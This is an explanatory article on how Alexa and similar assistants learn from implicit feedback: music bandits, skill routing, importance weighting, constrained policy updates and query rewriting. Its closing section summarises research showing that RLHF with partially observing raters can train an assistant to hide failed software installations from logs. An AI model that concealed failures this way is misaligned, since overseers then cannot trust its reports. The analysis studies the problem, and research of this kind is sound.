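The bandit also made mistakes. It interpreted "Burn the whole house down" as a request to play a song called "Burn" on a device called "whole house". The team suspect that it had learned to favour interpretations that name a device, because these are usually right. It also treated words such as "easy", "night" and "old" as genres, perhaps because genre requests like "country" work well.

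The team found these errors by looking at changes with playback rates below 40%, which would miss a wrong choice that people were happy to listen to. For example, when customers asked for an artist's "Greatest Hits", the bandit learned to shuffle the artist's most popular songs instead of looking for an album of that name. This raised playback, and many customers probably didn't mind, but the reward would be the same for customers who wanted the album and settled for the shuffle as for those who were happy with it.

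Amazon staff tested new functions on the live system before launch, which caused another problem. Their requests gave the bandit a constant stream of failures, presumably because testers had no reason to keep listening, so it could learn to avoid a new function before any customer had used it. The team switched off re-ranking for new functions until enough customers had tried them.

Errors in the reward can also affect later bandits. The system recalculates each interpretation's playback rate every day and gives it to the bandit as a feature, so wrongly counting an interpretation as successful makes the system more likely to choose it again. The playback history remains when the team installs a new bandit.

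### Using feedback to retrain the understanding model

A bandit corrects the understanding model's mistakes one request at a time, and the same feedback can supply labels for retraining that model. Moerchen and colleagues took 406,000 requests for which the bandit had found a better interpretation and treated its choices as correct. Retraining reduced errors on new examples of this kind by 55%. Since the bandit had labelled those examples too, this mainly shows that the model learned to reproduce the bandit's choices. Stronger evidence comes from an A/B test, which found improvements on two other music services whose customers' feedback was not used to train the bandit.

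Apple used listening in a similar way. If someone asked to "play play that song train" and listened to "Play That Song" by Train, the system labelled "play that song" as the title and "train" as the artist. If they stopped the music and found another song by hand, the system took the labels from that song. Human graders compared the old and new systems on about 5,000 requests, and the new system's share of unsatisfactory responses was about a quarter lower. The graders did not use listening time, so this is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the training signal would be.

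Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, extended the idea to ten kinds of Alexa request, including shopping and general knowledge. Their system looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as an interruption, followed by a rephrased request that worked. It then assumed that the successful interpretation was also right for the original request. (Query rewriting uses similar evidence to change the words of a request before Alexa interprets it.)

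Dissatisfaction shows that something went wrong but not which component caused it. In a sample of turns the detector had flagged, only 14.3% were due to misunderstanding the words. The others included speech recognition errors and correct interpretations that still led to bad responses. Park and colleagues trained a filter to find cases the understanding model could plausibly fix, which raised the share of understanding errors to 39%.

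The retrained system gave the same ranking as the old one more than 99% of the time. Expert annotators compared 2,000 requests on which the two differed and found the new interpretation better in 367 cases and worse in 196, with nearly all the rest tied. In a live test on about 20 intents, the detector flagged 42.2% of the requests whose interpretation had changed, down from 72.9%. The expert comparison suggests a much smaller improvement, but it is probably the safer guide because the detector had also helped choose the training labels. The two tests also used different samples, so their results aren't directly comparable.

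Some of the losses resemble the bandit's bias towards popular results. When a user who was trying out free content of a certain type asked for "Wings of Fire", the retrained system switched to another type of media, probably because more people ask for the title in that form. Park and colleagues suggest asking a clarifying question when a request is truly ambiguous.

Microsoft researchers tried to use emotion as the reward for an assistant that schedules meetings by email. In their system, NARLE, a positive reply earns 1, a negative reply −1 and a neutral one 0 (Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021, *NARLE*). The understanding model chooses an intent a, such as cancelling a meeting, for an email s. Training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

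R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

which makes the chosen intent more likely after a positive reward R and less likely after a negative one.

An email can be angry about something other than the assistant, so the researchers trained their emotion detector to treat general feelings as neutral. It was about 95% accurate, but they made its training data by inserting emotional sentences into emails at random places, so real replies may be harder to judge.

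In experiments, NARLE improved on a model trained with limited data by up to 43%. Feedback on only 15% of requests eventually worked about as well as feedback on all of them. When a third of that feedback was wrong, the system learned more slowly and was less accurate, by nearly 10 points in one task with six possible actions. These feedback rates were assumptions, so the results don't show how often real users would express emotion, or whether some correct actions would annoy them more than others.

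### Skill routing and its composite reward

Alexa must also decide which skill should handle a request. A skill is an application, such as shopping, weather or a game from an outside developer. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that chooses among pairs, each combining an interpretation of the request with a skill. For "get some cheeto puffs", the policy chose the shopping skill, while an earlier system, similar to the one Park and colleagues built, chose the question-answering skill.

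The router's reward combines implicit feedback, explicit feedback and the predictions of trained models into a measure of satisfaction. It replaces listening time, which would be a poor reward for a shopping request or a weather report. Amazon has not published the exact formula.

In an earlier paper, *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents*, Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained one such model using about 891,000 real conversations in which annotators had rated one of Alexa's responses from 1 to 5. The annotators could see a few of the surrounding turns. For example, a response counted as satisfactory if the user asked for "clocks" and listened to the Coldplay song for a minute, but not if Alexa failed to find "clock" and the user had to ask again.

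Any score of 3 or more counted as satisfactory. In the example given for a 3, a user asks for a song for the baby, and Alexa says that a certain skill can help and offers to enable it. A reward model trained on these labels would reward this offer as much as playing a song.

### Importance weighting: learning from an older policy's choices

The music bandit updates its weights during use, whereas the router, like some of MILABOT's policies, learns off-policy. The records contain only the results of an older policy's choices, so training requires estimating how well a new policy would have done on the same requests.

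Suppose the old policy sends one kind of request to question answering 90% of the time and to shopping 10% of the time. Question answering satisfies 30% of the users it serves, and shopping satisfies 80%. Out of 1,000 requests, the records will typically contain 270 satisfied users from question answering and 80 from shopping, for an average reward of 0.35.

A new policy would choose question answering 20% of the time and shopping 80% of the time. Its true average reward is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. Importance weighting recovers this figure by multiplying each recorded reward by the ratio w from MILABOT's training, the new policy's probability of choosing that option divided by the old policy's. The weight is 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 for question answering and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for shopping, so the estimate is

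(270 × 0.222 + 80 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.70

This works in general because the old policy's probabilities cancel. If r̄(a) is the average reward for option a on a request x, the expected value of the weighted reward is

Σ π_old(a | x) × [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × r̄(a) = Σ π_new(a | x) × r̄(a)

which is the new policy's average reward.

The estimate becomes unstable when the old policy rarely chose an option. If it had chosen shopping for only one request in 1,000, each shopping record would have a weight of 800. There is about a 45% chance that a set of 1,000 records would contain no satisfied shopping users, and the estimate would then be 0.06. With one satisfied shopping user it would be 0.86, and with two it would be 1.66, which is impossible because a satisfaction rate can't exceed 1.

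Training makes this worse because it searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Among thousands of rarely tried options, some will have succeeded by luck, and the new policy will shift towards them. Capping the weights reduces this risk but biases the estimate. With a cap of 10, the average estimate in this example would be only about 0.07, so the new policy would look far worse than it is.

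More records from the old policy cannot help evaluate options it never tried. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the estimate effectively gives such options a reward of zero. Untried options therefore look like failures when rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, but look perfect when rewards are 0 for success and −1 for failure. In the second case, a policy that chooses untried options 60% of the time can have a true average reward of −0.7 and still appear as good as one with an average of −0.1.

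Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: forbidding untried options, predicting their rewards from similar cases, and limiting how often a new policy may choose them. They found the limit particularly effective, partly because it needs less computation and still allows some untried options.

### Limiting how much each update can change

Kachuee and colleagues limit change by combining two models. One learns to copy the old policy, and the other learns to increase the reward. For each intent, they measure how often the second model agrees with the old policy, κ, and set a minimum level of agreement, κ_min. If κ is too low, the share of requests that goes to the copying model is

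(κ_min − κ) / (1 − κ)

If the reward-seeking model agrees with the old policy 80% of the time and the minimum agreement is 90%, this share is 0.10 / 0.20, or one half. If the copy of the old policy is exact, the combined policy agrees with the old one 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% of the time.

Before each release, the system also uses importance weighting to estimate the new policy's reward and checks it against limits set by experts. If the policy fails this check, the release stops and a person investigates. The estimates did not match the live rewards exactly, but the correlation between the two was 0.89.

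In a live test with about 6 million customers, the team released four policies, one per week, with a minimum agreement of 90% for each intent. The average reward was higher than under the earlier system and generally rose with successive releases, but it fell with the fourth. The estimates had predicted that fall, but it was within the limits, so the team went ahead with the release. Some individual changes improved the response and others made it worse. For example, when asked "what is the best song in the world", the new policy looked for music instead of answering the question.

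The copying model has a drawback, because it ignores whether a change would help. It blocks useful and harmful changes at the same rate within an intent. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, instead build the limits into training. They measure agreement as

agreement = 1 − ½ Σ |π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)|

and add a penalty to the training objective when agreement falls outside a chosen range. The training program adjusts the size of the penalty as it goes. Designers can set different ranges for different kinds of request, as in one of their offline tests:

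| Kind of request | Required agreement with the old policy |
|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99–100% |
| Music | 90–97% |
| General knowledge | 80–95% |
| All others | 98–100% |

The upper limits for music and general knowledge force the new policy to try at least some changes. The limit for shopping is strict because of the risk of losing sales.

Kachuee and Lee compared the two methods in live tests with a target of 99% agreement for every kind of request, using about 6 million customers for each:

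| Method | Change in reward | Agreement with the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model | −0.01% (not significant) | 98.13% |
| Limits built into training | +0.19% (significant) | 99.11% |

Building the limits into training gave a better reward with fewer changes. But the test gave each method only one week and one update, so it doesn't show how they compare over many updates.

Strict limits also slow down good changes. In the shopping example, raising the share sent to shopping from 10% to 80% gives an agreement of only 30%. With a 99% limit on that request, the policy could shift at most one percentage point per update, so the full change would take at least 70 updates.

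The limits protect against sudden mistakes, but a faulty reward can still do harm gradually. If the reward for offering to enable a skill is too high, each update can shift the policy slightly further towards making such offers, because the newly released policy becomes the reference for the next update. The gradual change gives people time to notice the problem if they monitor something other than the reward.

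### Complaints that the average reward missed

In *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems*, Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues (2023) added users' complaints to the same routing system. Some failures affected only a narrow group of requests, and they report that the reward was not very reliable for those requests. Staff usually fixed such failures with hand-written rules that overrode the policy, but the rules accumulated and could stop working after the next update.

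Ahuja and colleagues collected about 50 examples from 10 to 15 reported failures. They gave examples of the wrong choice the lowest possible reward and examples of the right choice the highest, then mixed both into ordinary training. They also tested every new policy on these examples and could block its release if it was likely to repeat a reported failure.

The retrained policy corrected about 70% of the failing examples in the training set, so the team might be able to retire a similar share of the rules. It also handled all the held-out examples, but there were fewer than 20, and they came from the same incidents. In a live test, the average reward was 87.80% with the change and 87.81% without it. Ahuja and colleagues present this as evidence that the corrections did no harm elsewhere. It also means that the team could not have used the average reward to tell whether they had fixed the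 failures that users complained about.

### From choosing skills to choosing models

Amazon rebuilt Alexa as Alexa+ in 2025. Amazon says its routing system sends each request to the most suitable of several large language models, balancing accuracy against speed. Developers who connect a service to Alexa+ no longer have to map users' phrases to intents, according to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025).

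Choosing a language model is also a contextual bandit problem if the system sees only the chosen model's answer. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router on this partial feedback. *OrcaRouter* (2026) starts from records in which every model's result is known, and can keep learning from live requests. Its reward combines answer quality, cost and operational penalties, so its designers must again decide how much quality to give up for a cheaper answer.

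## Alexa query rewriting: learning from rephrasings and interruptions

If speech recognition turns "play Imagine Dragons" into "play maj and dragons", Alexa may have no correct interpretation to choose from. Amazon therefore built a system that replaces such requests with better-worded ones before they reach the language understanding model. The system learns the replacements from customers whose first request failed but who succeeded after rephrasing it.

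*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes the original version of Alexa's query rewriting system. A daily job uses the logs to count what customers did, then updates a table of rewrites, choosing the rewrite with the highest estimated chance of success. This isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the system doesn't try out actions and adjust a policy to the rewards. But it infers success from customers' reactions, so a faulty definition of success can do the same harm as a misspecified reward.

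### No complaint counts as success

The system uses three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers. It groups each customer's requests on a device into sessions, starting a new one whenever more than 45 seconds pass between requests.

A session counts as a failure if the customer ends it by saying something like "stop" or "cancel", or gives up after Alexa reports an error or can't find what they asked for. Every other session counts as a success. If a customer says "stop" and then makes another request within the session, the system removes the "stop" and records only that the new request followed the earlier one.

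This rule uses implicit feedback. *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, a later overview of Alexa's learning systems by Liu, Guo and colleagues, reports that about 93% of the feedback on unsatisfactory responses was implicit, such as interruptions and rephrasings. Unprompted remarks made up about 2.5%, and answers to Alexa's questions made up the remaining 4.5%.

However, customers can stay silent after a bad response. Some let the wrong song play, as they do with the Amazon Music bandit. Someone who asks for a 7 a.m. alarm and gets one for 7 p.m. may not notice until the next morning. A failed attempt can also count as a success if the customer waits a minute before trying again, which starts a new session, or settles for a different album after failing to get the one they wanted. Conversely, "stop" counts as a failure even if the customer has simply heard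 enough of the weather forecast.

Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* describes a somewhat stricter test for music, in which a song has to play for a substantial time. This test is close to the playback reward, but it doesn't help with alarms.

The time between requests also affects what they mean. Suppose a customer asks for "Hello", gets a song by Pop Smoke, and then asks for "Hello" by Adele. After 6 seconds this is probably a correction, but after 60 seconds the customer may well have wanted both songs. In *RoBERTaIQ*, Gupta, Fan and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect unsatisfactory Alexa responses from the surrounding conversation. Its F1 score fell from 83.5% to about 75% without the timing of the requests. F1 combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of bad responses it catches. The 45-second rule separates a 6-second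 gap from a 60-second one, but it treats gaps of 6 and 40 seconds the same.

### The Markov chain and the rewrite rule

The rewriter first converts each request into an interpretation, so "Play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" count as the same request. This gives the system more data on each interpretation.

It combines all the sessions into an absorbing Markov chain. This is a network of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next, in which every path eventually reaches a state that it cannot leave. The ordinary states are the interpretations, and the two final states are success and failure. The probability of moving from interpretation s to interpretation t comes from simple counts:

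P(t | s) = (times t came directly after s) / (times s occurred)

The score for replacing s with t is

score(s → t) = N(s, t) × P(success | t)

where N(s, t) is the average number of times that a session starting at s reaches t. The score is therefore the probability that a session starting with s ends successfully with t. The system chooses the t with the highest score. If that is s itself, it leaves the request alone.

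Suppose "maj and dragons" always fails. Half the customers then say "imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest give up. The rewrite scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the original request scores 0, so the system will replace "maj and dragons" with "imagine dragons" for everyone. Customers who gave up therefore benefit from a rewrite the system learned from customers who rephrased.

Paths can also be longer and include repeated attempts. If Q is the matrix of probabilities for moving between interpretations, then Qⁿ gives the probabilities after n steps, and

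N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

In an example from Ponnusamy and colleagues, Alexa interprets a request for the album "Despicable Me" as a song called "stickable me". A quarter of the time the customer's next request gets the same interpretation, a quarter of the time the session fails, and half the time the customer tries one of two other wordings, both of which lead to "play despicable me", which succeeds. Allowing for repeats, the chance of reaching the successful request is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25² × 0.5 + … = 2/3, so the system replaces "stickable me" with "despicable me".

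The real network has about a million interpretations, too many to calculate N directly. About 97% of them lead to an ending within roughly five steps, so the program searches only that far. It stores the results in a lookup table, and Alexa applies them without telling the customer, because asking for confirmation each time would also be annoying.

| Recognised request | Rewrite | What the rewrite did |
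|---|---|---|
| play shadow by lady gaga | play shallow by lady gaga | Fixed a speech recognition error |
| don't ever play that song again | thumbs down this song | Used a phrase Alexa understands |
| turn the volume to half | volume five | Used a phrase Alexa understands |
| play island ninety point five | play island ninety eight point five | Fixed the customer's mistake |
| play swaggy playlist | shuffle my songs | Lost the playlist |
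| play carter five by lil wayne | play carter four by lil wayne | Changed the album |

### Fewer defects, as measured by another model

Annotators checked 5,679 different rewrites from the Markov chain and judged 93.4% of them accurate. For every rewrite that made the customer's experience worse, 12 made it better. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests reached only 55.2% accuracy on the same requests. That comparison favours the Markov chain, though, because the test contained only requests that the chain had rewritten.

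Amazon then compared live requests with and without rewriting for more than two weeks. Rewriting reduced the rate of defects, meaning unsatisfactory responses, by more than 30%. Three months after launch, the ratio of helpful to harmful rewrites was 11.8, close to the annotators' estimate. This ratio includes only rewrites with a statistically significant effect, and it weights them equally whether they affect a few hundred people or a million.

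A trained model counted the defects in the live test, so the 30% figure depends on how well that model detects dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues later checked a similar model against human annotators on 20,000 requests. Rewriting reduced defects by 19.8% according to the model and by 17.1% according to the annotators, so the model slightly overestimated the improvement.

Annotators don't know for certain what a customer wanted either. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people pursued set goals with Alexa and rated its responses. Annotators' average ratings correlated with these users' ratings at 0.76. This is good agreement for such a subjective judgement, but only eight users took part, and annotators could still miss some kinds of disappointment.

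### Rewrites that change the request

Some bad rewrites turn a specific request into a generic one, as when "play swaggy playlist" becomes "shuffle my songs". Customers whose request keeps failing try many different things, and they often end up at the same simple request that works.

The scoring rule encourages this because a rewrite's score depends on both how many customers reach it and how often it succeeds. Suppose that when Alexa mishears a request as "maj and dragons", only 20% of customers repeat "imagine dragons" clearly enough, which then succeeds 90% of the time, while 40% give up and ask for pop music, which succeeds 95% of the time. "Imagine dragons" scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and "play pop music" scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The system would then respond to "maj and dragons" with pop music, even though these customers wanted Imagine Dragons. Ponnusamy and colleagues consider such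 errors easy to correct, either with rules or with a model that ranks the rewrites afterwards.

Other bad rewrites replace the item the customer named with a different one. In *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, a longer version of the original paper, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2021) trace many of these to new releases not yet available on Alexa. For example, customers who asked for Lil Wayne's newer album couldn't get it and played the older one instead, so the system learned to rewrite "Carter five" as "Carter four". The rewrite was reasonable until the new album arrived, but then it sent people who asked for that album to the wrong one. Amazon Science gives a similar example, in which customers who can't get a song all play the same chart hit instead.

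These errors are harder to filter out because a good rewrite often changes the title too. "Shadow" to "Shallow" and "Carter five" to "Carter four" look much alike in the logs, since in both cases customers changed one word and stopped complaining. But only the customers who asked for Lady Gaga's "Shallow" got what they had originally wanted.

Pooling everyone's behaviour can also produce rewrites that suit most customers and harm the rest. Liu and colleagues' later system partly addresses this with a separate index of each customer's past requests. When asked about the weather in Wilkeson, it can choose the town in Washington for most people and a similarly named place in California for someone who lives there.

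### Checking rewrites after launch

Amazon added a check that compares each rewrite's defect rate with the original request's and removes the rewrite if its rate is significantly higher. The 2021 version runs every four hours, so it can respond to a new album sooner than the daily job.

One example in the 2021 paper shows how little data there can be for judging a rewrite. When Alexa left "play walk hard by dewey cox" unchanged, 6 of 8 attempts failed. When it shortened the request to "play walk hard", 8 of 24 failed. Ponnusamy and colleagues conclude that the rewrite helps, but an advantage this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is above their own threshold of 1%. The system keeps the rewrite anyway, because it removes only those it can show to be harmful.

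For rare requests, the system predicts defect rates from features such as the request's intent and named items, which lets it use evidence from similar rewrites. It predicted that shortening "play happier by DJ Marshmello" to "play happier" would raise the defect rate from 31% to 61%, so the system would remove that rewrite.

The check was fairly precise but missed most of the bad rewrites. Annotators examined 152 of the rewrites it removed and found that 113 (74%) were bad. About 6.4% of all distinct rewrites were bad, and the check caught only about 13% of those. Ponnusamy and colleagues say these figures would improve if common requests counted for more, since the check has more evidence about them.

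### Learning from its own rewrites

The logs recorded what customers did without the rewriter until it launched, after which each new day of logs included its effects. Amazon researchers found in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) that this made later versions of the model worse.

Once Alexa replaces "maj and dragons" with "imagine dragons", the right band plays and most customers have no reason to rephrase. If the system attributes this outcome to the words it originally recognised, "maj and dragons" begins to look like a successful request, and the system drops the rewrite that was working. The failures return, customers start rephrasing again, and the system relearns the rewrite, which restarts the cycle.

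The earlier figures give a rough idea of the timing. Suppose a share f of the logged requests for "maj and dragons" were rewritten, and 90% of those succeeded. Leaving the request alone then appears to succeed with probability 0.9f. Customers rephrase only when the request isn't rewritten, so the rewrite scores 0.45(1 − f). Leaving the request alone scores higher once f passes one third.

If the system learns from the last 90 days and the number of requests is steady, this happens after 30 days. The system then drops the rewrite, and the misleading successes start leaving the data only 60 days later. Customers would have a working rewrite for only about one month in three.

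One fix is to treat each rewrite as if the customer had said it. The logs would then show "maj and dragons" followed by "imagine dragons", and the system would keep the rewrite. This method can also preserve bad rewrites, because it counts the system's own choices as evidence from customers.

For example, suppose half the customers who can't get "Carter five" ask for "Carter four", and 80% of those keep listening. The rewrite scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Once Alexa makes the change for everyone, every customer appears in the logs to switch to "Carter four". If only half of them keep listening, because many never wanted the older album, the score rises to 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, even though the rewrite now satisfies a smaller share of the people who get it. When the new album comes out, the logs won't show that the original request would now work, because Alexa no longer tries it.

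### Weighting rewrites by evidence that they helped

The 2022 correction combines these two ways of counting. For each rewrite, it estimates the probability w that the rewrite helped. In effect, a share w of each rewritten session counts as the customer switching to the new wording, and the remaining 1 − w counts as an outcome of the original request.

The evidence comes from a model like the one Gupta and colleagues built, which predicts whether each response satisfied the customer. The correction represents uncertainty about each success rate with a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. If all success rates are equally likely at the start, the distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which narrows as evidence accumulates.

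A simplified version of the calculation sets the weight w to the probability that the rewrite has a higher success rate than the original request. If "maj and dragons" succeeded in none of 10 attempts without a rewrite and in 9 of 10 with one, w is above 99.9%. Nearly all the rewritten sessions then count in favour of the rewrite, so its success no longer leads the system to drop it.

After the new Lil Wayne album comes out, the request "Carter five" might succeed in 9 of 10 attempts without the rewrite and 10 of 20 with it. The weight is then about 2%. If all the sessions in the daily data had the rewrite and half of them succeeded, the rewrite would score 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, compared with 0.49 for leaving the request alone, so the system would drop the rewrite.

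This comparison requires some recent requests that Alexa has not rewritten. In the experiments that Liu and colleagues report, Alexa deliberately left unchanged 2% of the requests it would otherwise have rewritten. The customers who made those requests got worse service on average, but without the unchanged requests Amazon could not have measured whether rewriting still helped.

The correction improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 27.45% over the earlier Markov model. This area measures how well a model finds the requests that need rewriting without making too many bad changes. Over successive updates, the corrected model's F1 score rose while the earlier model's fell. This is the most direct evidence that the feedback loop was harmful and that the correction dealt with it.

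In live tests, defects fell by 22.73% to 31.22%, depending on the language. Liu and colleagues describe Amazon's tests of this kind as comparisons with no rewriting. The original system had already cut defects by over 30% on that comparison, so the live results don't show how much the correction added.

The correction also depends on the model that estimates customer satisfaction. The basic version of Gupta and colleagues' model missed about one in six bad responses. If it missed them equally often with and without rewriting, the comparison would usually still favour the better option. But it probably misses more of them with rewriting, because a failed rewrite may lead Alexa to play a plausible album that the customer didn't ask for, whereas after an unchanged request fails, Alexa often says that it can't find the item, which is easy to detect.

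Suppose an unchanged request fails half the time and the model detects every failure, while the rewrite fails 60% of the time and the model detects only 70% of those failures. The rewrite then appears to succeed 58% of the time, against 50% for the original request, even though it fails more often. The weights prevent the system from misinterpreting its own interventions, but they can't correct for customers who accept a wrong result without complaint.

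### Trying the original words again

The system that Liu and colleagues describe also makes some of these decisions during live use. For each request, it chooses among the original words, the available rewrites and a clarifying question such as "Did you mean play Staring at the Sun?" It uses Thompson sampling, like the Amazon Music bandit, with a beta distribution for each option's success rate.

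This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the satisfaction model supplying the reward. If a new song called "Fearless" becomes popular overnight, the system can learn before the next daily job runs that its old rewrite to "Fearless by Taylor Swift" no longer suits most people.

The clarifying question provides evidence that Alexa can't get from whether the customer keeps listening, because a customer who would let the wrong song play might still say no if Alexa asked first.

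Rewriting also does not correct errors in Alexa's underlying models, as Amazon Science notes. Liu and colleagues therefore use some of the same sessions to find training examples for those models. If speech recognition returns "play evil rain" and the customer then repeats "play it will rain" more slowly, the similar sound of the two requests suggests that the recogniser was at fault, and the system can use the pair to retrain it. Rephrasing is less straightforward evidence in chatbot conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from using it to improve responses.

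## Raters who see only part of what the system did

Alexa doesn't tell customers when it rewrites a request, so they can judge only the response. Users of newer assistants may see even less of what the system did. For example, ChatGPT can read web pages that the user never sees, and the user still rates its reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what a system learns from raters who see only part of what it did. In this analysis, the system sees everything that happens and the rater has to guess the rest, whereas on the Cambridge restaurant line the system had to guess the caller's goal.

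The analysis is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. Raters choose the better of two behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score the reward model gives it.

### What the training maximises

Let s be everything that happened in one session, G(s) its true return, and o = O(s) the part that the rater sees. Different sessions can look the same, so the rater fills the gap with a belief B(s | o), a probability for each session that could lie behind what she saw. To her, o is worth the average

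(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

over all sessions s. Lang and colleagues assume that she prefers o to o′ with probability

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how reliably she picks the option she values more. With β = 1, she picks an option that seems 2 points better 88% of the time.

Standard RLHF uses the same formula with the true returns G(s) and G(s′) in place of her estimates, as if she had seen both sessions in full. Suppose each session always looks the same to her. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns her estimate, G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)), plus a constant that makes no difference. Training looks for the policy π with the highest

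J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the sessions that π produces

This is how good the policy looks to the rater on average. The designers wanted the highest J(π), the average of the true return G(s).

J_obs and J would be equal if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves. She could then allow for failures she couldn't see, because she would know how often they happen. But training keeps changing the policy, so her beliefs about it may be out of date.

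### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error E⁺ of a session is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaged over a policy's sessions, they give

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy can raise its score by doing better work, by making the rater overrate it more, or by making the rater underrate it less.

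Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher J_obs and a higher average E⁺, so it looks better and the rater overrates it more. In overjustification, the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J, so the rater underrates it less but it performs worse.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't also maximise J_obs. This follows from the equation above. RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which means that its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both.

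"Deceptive" here refers to the effect on the rater's beliefs, so a policy can meet the definition without any intention to mislead. Overjustification is a problem because it takes effort away from the task, even though informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor describing last week's work. Fifteen minutes would have been enough, and no time remains to plan the next steps.

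### An assistant that installs software

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs one software package and can then try to install another. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can stop after the first package, try the second openly, or try it in a way that keeps any failure out of the log.

Installing the first package earns 1 point. Installing the second adds 10, failing to install it openly subtracts 5, and hiding that failure subtracts 6. The extra point is a penalty for hiding, which Lang and colleagues vary. If only the first package appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried the second and hidden the failure.

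Suppose the second installation works half the time, and a rater whose log doesn't mention it thinks there is a 50% chance that the system hid a failure and a 50% chance that it stopped. A hidden failure has a true return of −5 and stopping has a true return of 1, so she values the log at their average, −2. An open failure has a return of −4, so hiding the failure makes it look 2 points better. The table also shows a case where the installation rarely works and the rater is very suspicious.

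| Policy | True return, 50% chance of success | As seen by a rater with 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | As seen by a rater with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first package | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try the second openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the second and hide failures | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, trying openly is best, but RLHF selects a policy that hides failures. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overrates that policy by 1.5 points on average. Hiding beats trying openly whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6, because she then rates a silent log above an open failure.

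Making raters more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. In the second case, the assistant should stop because the installation will probably fail, but a suspicious rater marks it down for the silent log that stopping produces. RLHF therefore makes the assistant attempt the installation openly. This behavior, called overjustification, wastes 3.5 points to show that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

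With these rewards, stopping is the best policy whenever the chance of success is below one third. Yet RLHF never selects stopping if the installation has any chance of working, because hiding failures always looks better to raters. Hiding failures produces the same silent log as stopping when the installation fails, and a visible success when it works.

In another example, the ordinary log reports failures but not successes. The assistant can instead produce a detailed log that reports both, though the rater would slightly prefer not to read it. The best policy is to install the second package with the ordinary log. If the rater assumes that the installation succeeded whenever the log doesn't mention it, RLHF trains the assistant to skip the installation, since she will credit it with a success anyway. If she instead assumes that the assistant skipped it, RLHF trains the assistant to produce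 the detailed log.

### What remains unknown even with a perfect model of the rater

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it ignores the rater's limited view. A learner that knew her beliefs could instead look for a return function that explains her choices given what she saw. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all her choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

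The constant c is harmless. Γ converts a reward for each state into a return for each session, so im Γ contains every return function that some reward could produce. ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she sees. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of these sets the ambiguity. No amount of feedback can distinguish between return functions that differ only by a member of the ambiguity.

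In the main installation example, the ambiguity can lead to a harmful policy. A successful second installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide failures. Suppose the rater thinks the two settings are equally likely. A learner could add 10 points to the reward for success with hiding and subtract 10 from the reward for success without it, without contradicting any of her choices. At a 50% chance of success, hiding would then earn 8 points and trying without hiding would earn −1.5, so the learner would choose to hide failures even with an exact model of her beliefs.

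The information that raters don't see can change which policy is best, whereas potential-based shaping changes the reward but keeps the same best policy. Lang and colleagues construct a case where a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF would.

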